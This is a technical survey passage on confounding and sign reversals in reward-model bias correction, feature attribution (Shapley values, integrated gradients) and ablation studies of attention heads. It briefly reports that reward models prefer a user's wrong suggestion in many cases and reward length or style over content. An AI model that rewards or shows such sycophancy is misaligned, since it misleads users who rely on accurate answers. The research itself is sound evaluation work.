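To correct length bias, Fein and colleagues calculated the difference between the mean final-layer activations of verbose and concise correct solutions, then removed the activations' component along that direction before the model computed its score. If the last step from activations to score is linear, the two groups must then have equal average scores on the data used to find the direction, so the correction has to be tested on other data. On RewardBench 2, it reduced DeBERTa's correlation between reward and length from 0.611 to 0.067. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it raised the correlation slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305, as one would expect if the correction removed a penalty on length.

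Each reward model also ranked 64 responses to the same prompt. Holding the prompt fixed matters because questions that call for longer answers may also attract higher scores. On new mathematics problems, the average size of the correlation between reward and length within a prompt fell from 0.076 to 0.007. Accuracy when choosing the top-ranked solution rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, so the remaining length bias had lowered accuracy only slightly on these problems.

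Fein and colleagues applied the same kind of correction to expressions of confidence, with opposite effects on different models. A good reward model should favour "confidence: high" after correct answers and "confidence: low" after wrong ones. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.182 to 0.386 in Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.350 to 0.129 in Skywork-Llama-8B. In the second model, the directions apparently carried useful information as well as bias. Removing only half of the component along them avoided the drop.

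Even on questions that the reward models could answer correctly, a user's wrong suggestion led them to prefer the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this sycophancy without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other harm.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted a reward model's training data to try to make the model rely less on style. They estimated how giving more weight to each of 74,508 preference pairs would affect the model's errors on the benchmark RM-Bench, used the estimates to calculate new weights, and retrained the model. RM-Bench has three versions of each correct and incorrect answer (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting) and compares every version of the correct answer with every version of the incorrect one. The correct answer has the richer style in "Easy"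 comparisons, and the incorrect answer has it in "Hard" ones.

Accuracy on Hard comparisons rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on Easy ones fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. When the styles matched, it went from 70.6% to 69.1%, so the retrained model relied less on style but was no better at judging content. Subtracting Hard accuracy from Easy accuracy gives a measure of how much a richer style helps:

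| Type of prompt | Style advantage before | Style advantage after |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | +60.6 | −0.4 |
| Code | +43.9 | +43.8 |
| Mathematics | +67.3 | +42.1 |
| Safety, should refuse | +2.2 | −7.0 |
| Safety, should answer | +21.4 | −36.9 |
| Overall | +45.2 | +17.0 |

The correction reduces the bias overall, but its effect depends on the type of prompt. It nearly eliminates the bias for chat, leaves it unchanged for code, and greatly overcorrects for borderline requests that a model should answer. A developer who looked only at the bottom row would miss that the bias had reversed for both types of safety prompt.

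For comparison, Wang and colleagues reweighted the pairs by length alone, with weights of similar size. This overcorrected, making Hard accuracy higher than Easy accuracy, and reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2 much more. Length is therefore too crude to identify the pairs that cause the bias, but it does explain why formatting appeared to matter. The weights' correlations with differences in numbered lists, bullet points and headings were −0.075, −0.073 and −0.063 across all pairs, but −0.006, +0.005 and −0.018 among pairs of nearly equal length. The bullet-point correlation changes sign, but it is too close to zero to count as a reversal.

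These results partly reflect the choice of target, because the researchers used RM-Bench both to calculate the weights and to measure the improvement. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings.

### Social bias with length matched

Controlling for length sometimes makes little difference, even when length is a plausible confounder. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compares how reward models score stereotypical and unrelated continuations of a short text. The unrelated sentences were shorter, averaging 6.6 words against 8.4, so a preference for length could have looked like a preference for stereotypes. The paper measures preferences in log-odds, where 0 means no preference and negative values mean the model prefers the stereotypical sentence. When the unrelated sentences were matched for length, all five models studied closely kept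 the same sign and their preferences became slightly stronger. Four of them had scored between −1.86 and −2.88, and with matched lengths they scored between −2.02 and −3.17. The fifth, InternLM2-7B, went from +0.23 to +0.31.

These scores mainly show that most models prefer a sentence that fits the context. Comparing stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences that both fit is a better test of bias. On that comparison, Skywork-8B's overall score was close to neutral (−0.037) because opposite preferences nearly cancelled. It favoured stereotypes about gender (−0.560) and profession (−0.315) and disfavoured those about race (+0.289) and religion (+0.416).

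The wording of the prompt mattered more than length. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez explicitly asked for a continuation of the text, InternLM2-7B's score for stereotypical versus unrelated sentences fell from +0.234 to −1.926, and its score for stereotypical versus anti-stereotypical sentences fell from +0.373 to −0.220. The claim that this model avoids stereotypes is therefore true for only one of these prompt formats.

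They also used a data set in which the two texts in each pair differ by a pronoun, so no language model had to rewrite anything. Even this does not isolate the pronoun completely, because replacing "she" with "they" sometimes requires changing "was" to "were". This happened in 34 of 240 pairs, and the reward models scored those pairs differently from the rest.

### Scores from a language-model judge

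Researchers also use general language models as judges that grade responses against written criteria. The same questions about confounding apply to a judge's scores, but those scores do not show what any reward model rewards. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) had a Gemini model rate the sycophancy of 8,830 responses from eight Gemini models on a scale from 1 to 5. The prompts fell into seven categories, and the models answered with no special instructions, with a simple instruction to challenge false premises, or with a detailed protocol.

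A correlation between length and sycophancy across all these responses would be hard to interpret. Without special instructions, the average sycophancy score ranged from 1.72 for unethical proposals to 3.27 for demands for praise. If one category also gets longer answers, length and sycophancy will correlate even if they are unrelated within every category. The protocol also links the two. It lengthens responses by making the model write out its checks before answering, and the average score was 1.42 with the protocol and 2.21 without instructions. The correlation should therefore be calculated separately for each category and set of instructions, where it may well differ in sign.

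Keough found a confounder of this kind when checking the Gemini judge against a second judge, DeepSeek V3. Gemini's sycophancy scores were higher than DeepSeek's by 0.56 points for the oldest generation of models, 0.50 for the next and 0.19 for the newest, which made Gemini look more lenient towards its own generation. But most of the comparisons for the newest generation came from a separate batch, collected later, where the difference was only 0.02. The apparent leniency disappeared in the batch that covered all three generations, where the differences were 0.56, 0.50 and 0.51.

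## Input attributions whose sign depends on how missing features are filled in

*Input attribution* divides credit for a single model output among the parts of the input, such as the words of a film review that the model has classified as positive. Most models cannot run on an input with a part missing, so the method has to replace that part with something to find the output without it. The choice of replacement can change the part's credit from negative to positive.

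### Shapley values

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. Applied to a model, the features are the team members, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. Reveal the features one at a time and record how much the output changes at each step. A feature's *Shapley value* is its average change over all possible orders:

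φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where M is the number of features, the sum runs over all M! orders, and S is the set of features revealed before feature i in each order. The credits always add up to the difference between the output for the full input and the output with nothing revealed.

The formula doesn't specify what v(S) should be when some features are missing. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares the two usual answers. The *interventional* version draws the missing features from their ordinary distribution, whatever the known features are, and averages the model's outputs. The *conditional* version draws them only from cases that match the known features. If a model uses height and weight and the known height is two metres, the interventional version fills in weights from people of all heights, while the conditional version uses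 only the weights of people who are two metres tall.

### A credit that changes sign

Suppose a model computes f = 2x₁ − x₂, where both features are standard normal and their correlation is 0.9. We want to explain its output of 1 at (1, 1). If only x₁ = 1 is known, the average value of the missing x₂ is 0 in the interventional version and 0.9 in the conditional version. Because the model is linear, only these averages matter.

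| Known features | Interventional output | Conditional output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 2 − 0 = 2 | 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 |
| x₂ | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

There are two orders, one that reveals x₂ first and one that reveals it after x₁. The interventional credit for x₂ is

[(−1 − 0) + (1 − 2)] / 2 = −1,

and the conditional credit is

[(0.8 − 0) + (1 − 1.1)] / 2 = +0.35.

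In the interventional version, the credit is 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. In the conditional version, it is 0.65 for x₁ and 0.35 for x₂. The credits add up to 1 in both versions. If the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is ρ, the conditional credit for x₂ is (3ρ − 2)/2, which is positive whenever ρ exceeds two thirds.

The 0.8 in the conditional calculation again comes from the omitted-variable formula, b + ad = −1 + 2 × 0.9. A high x₂ lowers the output directly, but it tends to occur with a high x₁, which raises the output by more. Once x₁ is known, x₂ is already expected to be 0.9, so learning its actual value lowers the expected output by only 0.1. This is a strict Simpson's reversal, since f rises with x₂ across the whole distribution but falls with x₂ at every fixed value of x₁. The interventional method never credits x₂ for what it implies about x₁, while the conditional method does so in the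 half of the orders where x₂ comes first.

### The dispute over the right version

The popular software package SHAP made the choice contentious. Its developers, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, defined its credits conditionally in 2017 but approximated them with the interventional version, which is easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the interventional version was right and the conditional definition wrong. In their example, the model outputs x₁, and a second feature, x₂, always equals x₁. Both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Conditional filling gives x₂ a credit of +0.25 when both are 1 and −0.25 when both are 0, although the model never uses x₂. Interventional filling gives x₂ zero credit in both cases.

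Their causal argument distinguishes the features of a real object from the numbers entered into the model. Real features may influence each other or share causes, but changing one entered number doesn't change the others. The interventional version therefore measures the effect of entering a value and requires no knowledge of how the real features are related.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, in which interventional credits were closer to the truth than conditional ones. These experiments add little, because Janzing and colleagues took a feature's true credit to be its coefficient times its deviation from its average. Chen and colleagues show that this is exactly the interventional Shapley value of a linear model, so the experiments could hardly have favoured the conditional version.

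The main objection to interventional filling is that it creates impossible inputs. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where interventional filling can combine "never married" with "husband". Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues showed in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) that such combinations can distort the credits. They generated data with 20 features that normally agree, apart from noise, and trained a detector to find outliers in which five of the features disagreed with the rest. Those five should receive the largest credits. Under interventional filling, they did not for about a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, because mixing values from different examples creates new outliers. Conditional credits had this problem far less often.

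Frye and colleagues also trained a network to predict income from census data, then trained it further to reduce its dependence on the feature for sex. The new network made the same prediction as the original in 98.5% of cases. The interventional credit for sex fell to zero, while the conditional credits stayed similar. Frye and colleagues conclude that interventional credits can hide discrimination. However, zero is a reasonable measure of the effect of changing only the recorded sex. It does not show whether the predictions still differ between men and women, since the network can infer sex from other features.

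Another example from Frye and colleagues resembles the kidney-stone data. Patients who receive more intensive treatment die more often because they are more severely ill, but among equally ill patients, treatment slightly lowers mortality. Frye and colleagues averaged each feature's credit towards the patients' actual outcomes. The average for treatment was negative in the interventional version and positive in the conditional version. If the effects of severity and treatment add, the interventional average is negative because the model lowers its predicted mortality for treated patients. These patients die more often than others, so the adjustment tends to move predictions away from the actual outcome. Frye and colleagues object that these averages should represent each feature's share of the model's accuracy, and information about treatment does not make the model less accurate.

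Chen and colleagues argue that the two versions suit different purposes. Their first example is rejected loan applicants who want to know what would change the model's decision. They ranked features by each kind of credit and set the highest-ranked ones to their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much more when they used the interventional ranking, which is unsurprising because this test closely matches what interventional credits measure. Their second example is biologists looking for genes that affect a drug response. They simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that used few of them. More of the 40 ranked highly by conditional credit, because it also went to genes that correlated with the ones in the model.

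An interpretability claim about what a network does with its input therefore needs the interventional version. The conditional version measures how much learning a feature's value would help someone predict the network's output. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that both versions can credit suppressor variables, which improve a prediction but carry no information about the target on their own, so neither version identifies the features that do carry such information.

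*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another version, which measures the total effect of changing a feature in the world, including its effects on other features. In the example above, x₂ would get −0.55 if x₁ causes x₂, −0.1 if x₂ causes x₁, and −1 if a common cause explains their correlation. Unlike the other two versions, this one needs a causal diagram. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) offers a compromise that still intervenes on features but evaluates the model only in regions where data are common.

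### Integrated gradients and their baseline

*Integrated gradients* compare the input x with a single reference input x′, called the baseline. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along the way:

credit for feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line).

For f = 2x₁ − x₂ at (1, 1), the attribution to x₂ is −(1 − x′₂), where x′₂ is the baseline value of x₂. A baseline of 0 gives −1 and a baseline of 2 gives +1, although increasing x₂ lowers f at the same rate everywhere. The sign depends on both the direction of the effect and whether the input is above or below the baseline.

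The usual baseline for images is a black picture, but text has no obvious counterpart. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four options for the language model RoBERTa: zeros, the mask token's embedding (input vector), the padding token's embedding, and the average of all embeddings. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the end-of-sequence token for models that generate text and describes it as neutral, although the token still carries information because it signals that the text is over.

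*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that the mask token is a meaningful baseline for its own model, which learned to fill in masked tokens at every position. Models that only predict the next token never learned to treat any input as a sign that information is missing. The argument is a good reason to prefer the mask token in models trained with it, but most current language models have no equally natural baseline.

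### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Even with an agreed baseline, a positive credit does not mean that increasing the feature would increase the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about methods that are complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its credits add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline, which can be one input or a distribution of inputs. It is *linear* if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's credit depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and interventional Shapley values have both properties under mild conditions.

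The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the possible models include fairly simple piecewise linear functions. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition. Under these assumptions, some model exists for every combination of behaviour near the input and credit. One can construct it by leaving a model unchanged near the input and changing its outputs further away until the average output over the baseline produces the desired credit.

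A user who sees only the credit therefore cannot reliably tell whether the output rises or falls with the feature, or whether it responds at all. For any rule that uses the credit to decide between two of these behaviours, the worst-case rates of correctly recognising each one add up to at most 1, which guessing also achieves. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero as evidence that an eligibility criterion had no effect. The theorem shows that this inference is not valid in general.

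The failure can occur even in a simple model such as f(x) = x² − x. At x = 1, the output is 0. Its average over a baseline distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.6 is 0.6, so the credit is −0.6. But the slope at x = 1 is +1, so a small increase in x raises the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under similar conditions, the credit has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time for models of the form axⁿ − x with a random coefficient a.

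The main theorem concerns the worst case over all possible models, which trained models might never reach. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets. They used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Predictions from Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but were also near chance on images. The experiments did not include language models, and the proof does not cover conditional Shapley values.

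Some narrower tasks remain feasible. If the model is linear, dividing a feature's credit by its distance from the baseline gives the exact slope. For any smooth model, the gradient reliably describes the effect of very small changes to the input. For larger changes, a researcher can measure the effect by running the model on many altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's sensitivity to a group of ten features over 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the output cannot change faster than the input. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together, so this approach is better suited to questions about a few features than to searching a long prompt.

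### Missing words in language models

Deleting words from a prompt often leaves text unlike anything in the training data. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) uses the term *missingness bias* for the systematic distortion of predictions on such inputs. The same problem affects tests of whether an attribution is *faithful*, meaning that the words it ranks highest strongly affect the model's predictions.

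Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much the filling method changes the evaluation of an attribution. They ranked tokens by attention weights or by gradients in seven language models on four classification tasks, with 500 examples per task. They kept the top 20% of tokens and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples. They scored each selection by its *win rate*, the share of 50 random selections of the same size that preserved the model's prediction less well. A win rate of 50% is chance level.

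| Model, task and attribution | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, logical inference, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.2, logical inference, gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.2, long film reviews, attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, logical inference, attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |

The most extreme case is Llama-3.2 on logical inference, where attention looks slightly better than the gradient when the other words are deleted but worse than random selection when they are replaced. Changing the filling method moved five of the 28 model-task combinations for attention across the study's 55% threshold for positive evidence. On short texts, the median gap was only 1.7 percentage points.

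With deletion, 18 of 56 attributions had win rates below 50%, though two of these were above 49%, hardly different from chance. Fourteen of the 18 were based on gradients, and these often ranked words such as "a" at the start of a sentence highest. The comparison with random selections matters for the same reason as the comparison with random directions in steering experiments. In a further test on written reasoning, Basu and Chakraborty found that removing almost any steps damaged the output, so a score without a random comparison often made poor explanations look faithful.

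Replacement preserves a text's length more than its meaning, although Basu and Chakraborty present it as a way to keep inputs closer to normal text. In their example, a phrase from a film review becomes "gorgeous a seductive an". The replacement words do not depend on the words around them, so replacement is closer to interventional than to conditional filling. When the two methods disagree, neither result can be taken as the true one. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both and treating the gap as a measure of uncertainty.

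The amount of text kept can also distort a comparison between attribution methods. Some tests keep each word with a probability equal to its credit, on a scale from 0 to 1, and blank out the rest. A method with an average credit of 0.6 keeps about six words in ten, and one with an average of 0.2 keeps about two, so the first may preserve the output better even if it ranks the words worse. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) corrects this by raising each method's credits to a power that gives every method the same average. Squaring credits of 0.8 and 0.4, for example, lowers their average from 0.6 to 0.4 without changing their order. In tests on Llama and Mistral models with this correction, the paper's own method did well when the test removed the highly credited words, but no method was consistently best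 when the test kept them.

Random sampling also complicates attribution for models that generate text. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that some guarantees of Shapley values can fail when the same prompt produces different outputs. An irrelevant word could then get credit only because the answer varied between two runs.

Conditional filling is possible for prompts because a language model itself supplies probabilities for missing words. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score each prompt token by

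log [P(response | full prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown)].

The denominator averages over every token in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model assigns it given the rest of the prompt. A negative score means that the likely alternatives would, on average, have made the response more probable. One prompt introduced a text with the word "Passage". Part of that word had a negative score for a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which assigned a higher probability to a token that would have turned the word into something like "Sentence". When the researchers made that change, the model gave a more coherent answer.

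Shilpika and colleagues tested eight small models on seven prompts and did not compare the scores with those from other ways of filling in tokens. The method also measures only what a token adds when all the others are known. In the worked example, this would give x₂ a credit of −0.1, while averaging over both orders gives +0.35. If the rest of the prompt fully determines a token, its score is zero however heavily the model relies on it. They found that most tokens with scores near zero were easy to predict from context, so a low score often reflects redundancy in the prompt and is poor evidence that the model ignores the token.

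## Crediting attention heads and layers when other parts compensate

Attribution can also divide credit for an output among a network's components, such as attention heads and layers. Researchers often ablate a component and treat the drop in performance as its importance. As with missing words in a prompt, they have to choose what to put in its place. Later components also receive the altered activations and may change their own outputs in response. These changes can hide most of the ablated component's contribution, or make a component that raises an output appear to lower it.

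### Direct, indirect and total effects

Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads and an MLP, a small network that processes every token position separately. The heads and MLPs add their outputs to the residual stream, and the model converts the final total into logits. Apart from a normalisation step just before this conversion, a token's logit is a sum with one term per component.

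McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, distinguish three effects of a component. With the sign chosen so that a helpful component has a positive effect, they are:

- The *direct effect* is the drop in the output when a researcher ablates the component and holds all the others at their original values.
- The *total effect* is the drop when the later components recompute their outputs from the altered activations, as they do in an ordinary ablation.
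- The *indirect effect* is the drop when the component keeps its original output but the later ones take the values they would have after its ablation.

If the output is a plain sum, the total effect equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect.

Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of the correct token, and later heads offset 2.5 of this. Ablating the head then lowers the logit by only 0.5. Two different mechanisms can produce this result:

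| Mechanism | State of the model | Head | Later heads | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Intact | +3 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| Erasure | Head ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | Intact | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Backup | Head ablated | 0 | +2.5 | 2.5 |

In both cases the direct effect is 3, the indirect effect is −2.5 and the total effect is 0.5. With erasure, the later heads cancel most of the head's output whenever the model runs, while with backup they are inactive until the head is missing. Researchers can tell the two mechanisms apart by examining the later heads' outputs in the intact model, but not by the size of the drop, which is the same for both.

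If the later heads offset 3.5 instead of 2.5, the total effect is −0.5. Ablating the head now raises the logit of the correct token, even though the head's own output also raises it. The arithmetic matches the omitted-variable formula, with b = 3 and ad = −3.5, but here the later heads are mediators. The total effect therefore correctly describes how removing the head changes the output, and is not a biased estimate of the direct effect.

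### Backup and negative heads in GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found both kinds of compensation in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. They studied how the model completes sentences that mention two people. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the model should complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

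Their explanation involves 26 heads. Three *name mover* heads attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and raise its logit, while two *negative name mover* heads also attend to it but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads keep the model from being too confident, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

To measure a head's direct effect, the researchers replaced its output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and held all other heads fixed. They let the MLPs recompute, so their direct effects include influence that passes through MLPs, which McGrath and colleagues' definition excludes. The three name movers had the largest positive direct effects, but ablating them together reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

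Other heads compensated for the removed name movers. Several whose direct effects had been slightly positive became the main contributors, and Wang and colleagues labelled eight of these *backup name movers*. The negative heads also lowered the correct name's logit less than before, and one of them, head 7 in layer 10, changed sign and began to raise it. Two of the three name movers are in layer 9, so their outputs reach this head and can change what it adds, which makes it a mediator of their effect.

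Compensation also makes it hard to tell when an explanation is complete. Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside their circuit and got a logit difference within 0.46 of the full model's. A smaller circuit that left out the backup and negative heads came within 0.1. By this measure the smaller circuit explains the model better, even though it omits heads that affect the output.

A stricter test is to remove the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, then check whether their outputs still match. The smaller circuit failed when the researchers removed whole classes of heads, because the full model had other heads to compensate and the circuit did not. The larger circuit passed this version. However, a search for the most damaging sets of heads found some whose removal made the larger circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The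 26 heads therefore do not include everything the model can use for the task.

### Self-repair in larger models

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. Compensation therefore does not require dropout, although dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

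The researchers used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated each attention layer and each MLP in turn, replacing its output with what it had produced on other prompts, and recorded how the direct effects of all later layers changed. They expected a layer's total effect to be at least as large as its direct effect, since ablating a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. But for most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect.

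Two changes after an attention layer was ablated explained the difference between its direct and total effects. A later attention layer sometimes contributed more to the logit of the model's preferred token, and MLPs that normally lowered this logit lowered it less. Together, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, so a layer with a direct effect of 3 would have a total effect of about 0.9. The MLPs' share of the compensation grew with depth, and by layer 23 of 32 they accounted for nearly all of it.

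Early layers had almost no direct effect but large total effects, because later layers depend on their output. Ranking layers by direct effect would therefore undervalue the early ones, and ranking them by ablation would undervalue many middle layers.

Since these experiments removed whole layers and used only factual prompts, the compensation might have been a reaction to unusually severe damage. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads instead and used ordinary text from The Pile, a large training data set. They defined self-repair as

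self-repair = (change in logit) − (change in the head's direct effect).

In the example with a direct effect of 3, this is −0.5 − (−3) = 2.5. Every difference between the two effects counts as repair in this formula, so a positive value doesn't show that any component's purpose is to repair damage.

Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens, self-repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating a head that directly raised the correct token's logit increased that logit. This is the sign reversal in the example above. Averaging over many tokens can hide these cases.

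Part of the self-repair came from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream. If S falls to S′, the change in the correct token's logit is

(S/S′ − 1) × (original logit) + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect).

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.2 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.2 = +0.096. The logit rises even though the head's direct contribution is positive, because the remaining contributions are scaled up by 2%.

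Rushing and Nanda observed such increases when they replaced the output of a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M with zeros. This model computes attention and MLPs in parallel, so only the normalisation step comes after that head. Using zeros changes the length of the residual stream more than using an average or an output from other text. They recommend avoiding zeros or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

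They estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The figure is rough because they limited each token's share to between 0% and 100%. The paper elsewhere describes it as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

Much of the remaining repair came from a few MLP neurons that lowered the correct token's logit less after the ablation. In over 40% of cases in Llama-7B, a single neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect. These neurons differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest for more than 16% of the tokens examined, so a researcher cannot remove the compensation by disabling a fixed set of neurons.

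### Layers that partly reverse the one before

Layers also offset one another without any ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, using about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), consecutive layers in roughly the first two thirds of the network tended to add opposing vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both vectors have the same length, the second layer removes about a fifth of what the first added. Layers further apart showed no such opposition on average.

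Two layers' outputs could have a negative cosine without either layer affecting the other. Both layers read nearly the same residual stream, so an earlier signal might push their outputs in opposite directions. To test this, the researchers multiplied the first layer's contribution by factors from 0 to 2 before the second layer received it. The second layer opposed the contribution more strongly as the factor increased. When they removed the contribution, the second layer's output often pointed partly in the direction of the removed contribution, particularly early in the network. A shared earlier signal alone would have left the opposition unchanged, so the second layer must be responding to the first.

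The second layer responds selectively to the first layer's contribution. Among the fifty strongest directions in that contribution, which together accounted for at least 15% of its variance, the second layer cancelled many almost completely and strengthened others by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several possible features and the next removes those that do not fit the context, but they did not test this. Such cancellation could not by itself produce inverted-steering vectors, which would require overcorrection.

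GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern, but heads in GPT-2 small clearly compensate for one another. The average similarity between whole layers can therefore miss compensation that matters for a particular task.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Ablation can also give misleading results when two mechanisms share components. Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, which is called *in-context learning*. One proposed explanation involves *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. Another involves *function-vector heads*, whose outputs encode the task that the examples demonstrate. Adding those outputs to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

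In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head for induction by its attention pattern on repeated sequences of random tokens. For the function-vector score, they gave the model examples with shuffled answers, replaced the head's output with its average output on correct examples of the task, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

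The top 2% of heads by induction score hardly overlapped with the top 2% by function-vector score. Seven models had no head in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores were still related. In most models, function-vector heads were at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly high for function-vector score.

In their first ablation experiment, Yin and Steinhardt ranked heads by induction score and by function-vector score, then removed up to 20% of the heads from the top of each ranking. They tested the models on prompts that gave ten examples of a task followed by a new question. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing function-vector heads reduced it even more. Earlier researchers had taken the difference between induction heads and random heads as evidence that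 induction heads drive in-context learning.

The second experiment removed induction heads but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, accuracy fell only about as much as when random heads were removed. The reverse test, which removed function-vector heads but kept the top 2% of induction heads, still reduced accuracy substantially. The apparent effect of induction heads was therefore due mainly to heads that also carried function vectors. The overlap between the two groups had confounded the earlier result, and accounting for it made the effect vanish rather than reverse. In the smallest model, the two groups had similar effects.

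The control is imperfect because heads just outside the protected 2% can still score highly on both measures. This overlap makes the result for induction heads more convincing, since it should have made removing them look more harmful. But some of the damage from removing function-vector heads may have come from lost induction.

The comparison also favours function-vector heads because their score measures an effect on answers to this kind of task, whereas the induction score measures attention to random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks for scoring and testing, so they did not select heads for the test tasks themselves. However, they still selected only the function-vector heads for improving answers.

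A small drop after removing induction heads shows that the trained model can manage without them, but other heads may have compensated for the loss. Rushing and Nanda informally observe that induction heads do not seem to be self-repaired, which makes this less likely.

Induction heads may also have mattered earlier in training. In the Pythia models, they appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, when accuracy on the example-based tasks began to rise. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many of them had started with high induction scores that later declined, but no head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction helps models learn the function-vector mechanism. Removing induction heads during training could test this, whereas ablating heads in a finished model cannot.

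### How the metric changes the ranking

The order of the two groups also depends on what researchers mean by in-context learning. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Catherine Olsson and colleagues proposed induction heads as the main mechanism of in-context learning, which they measured by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. A lower loss means that the model gave the actual token a higher probability.

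In Yin and Steinhardt's larger models, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed with model size. The ranking for accuracy was the opposite. Neither ranking corrects the other, because this measure concerns how much a long context helps with ordinary text, while accuracy concerns how well a model infers a task from examples.

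A difference between losses can also improve when the model gets worse. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports that ablating most other heads seemed to increase in-context learning. Invented losses show how this can happen:

| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Head ablated | 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

The ablation makes both predictions worse, but it harms the earlier one more because the later one can draw on more context. The paper suggests a similar explanation, that context helps with tokens the model could previously predict without it. The sign can reverse even if no other head compensates, and reporting the two losses separately would reveal the problem.

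### Locating a fact and editing it

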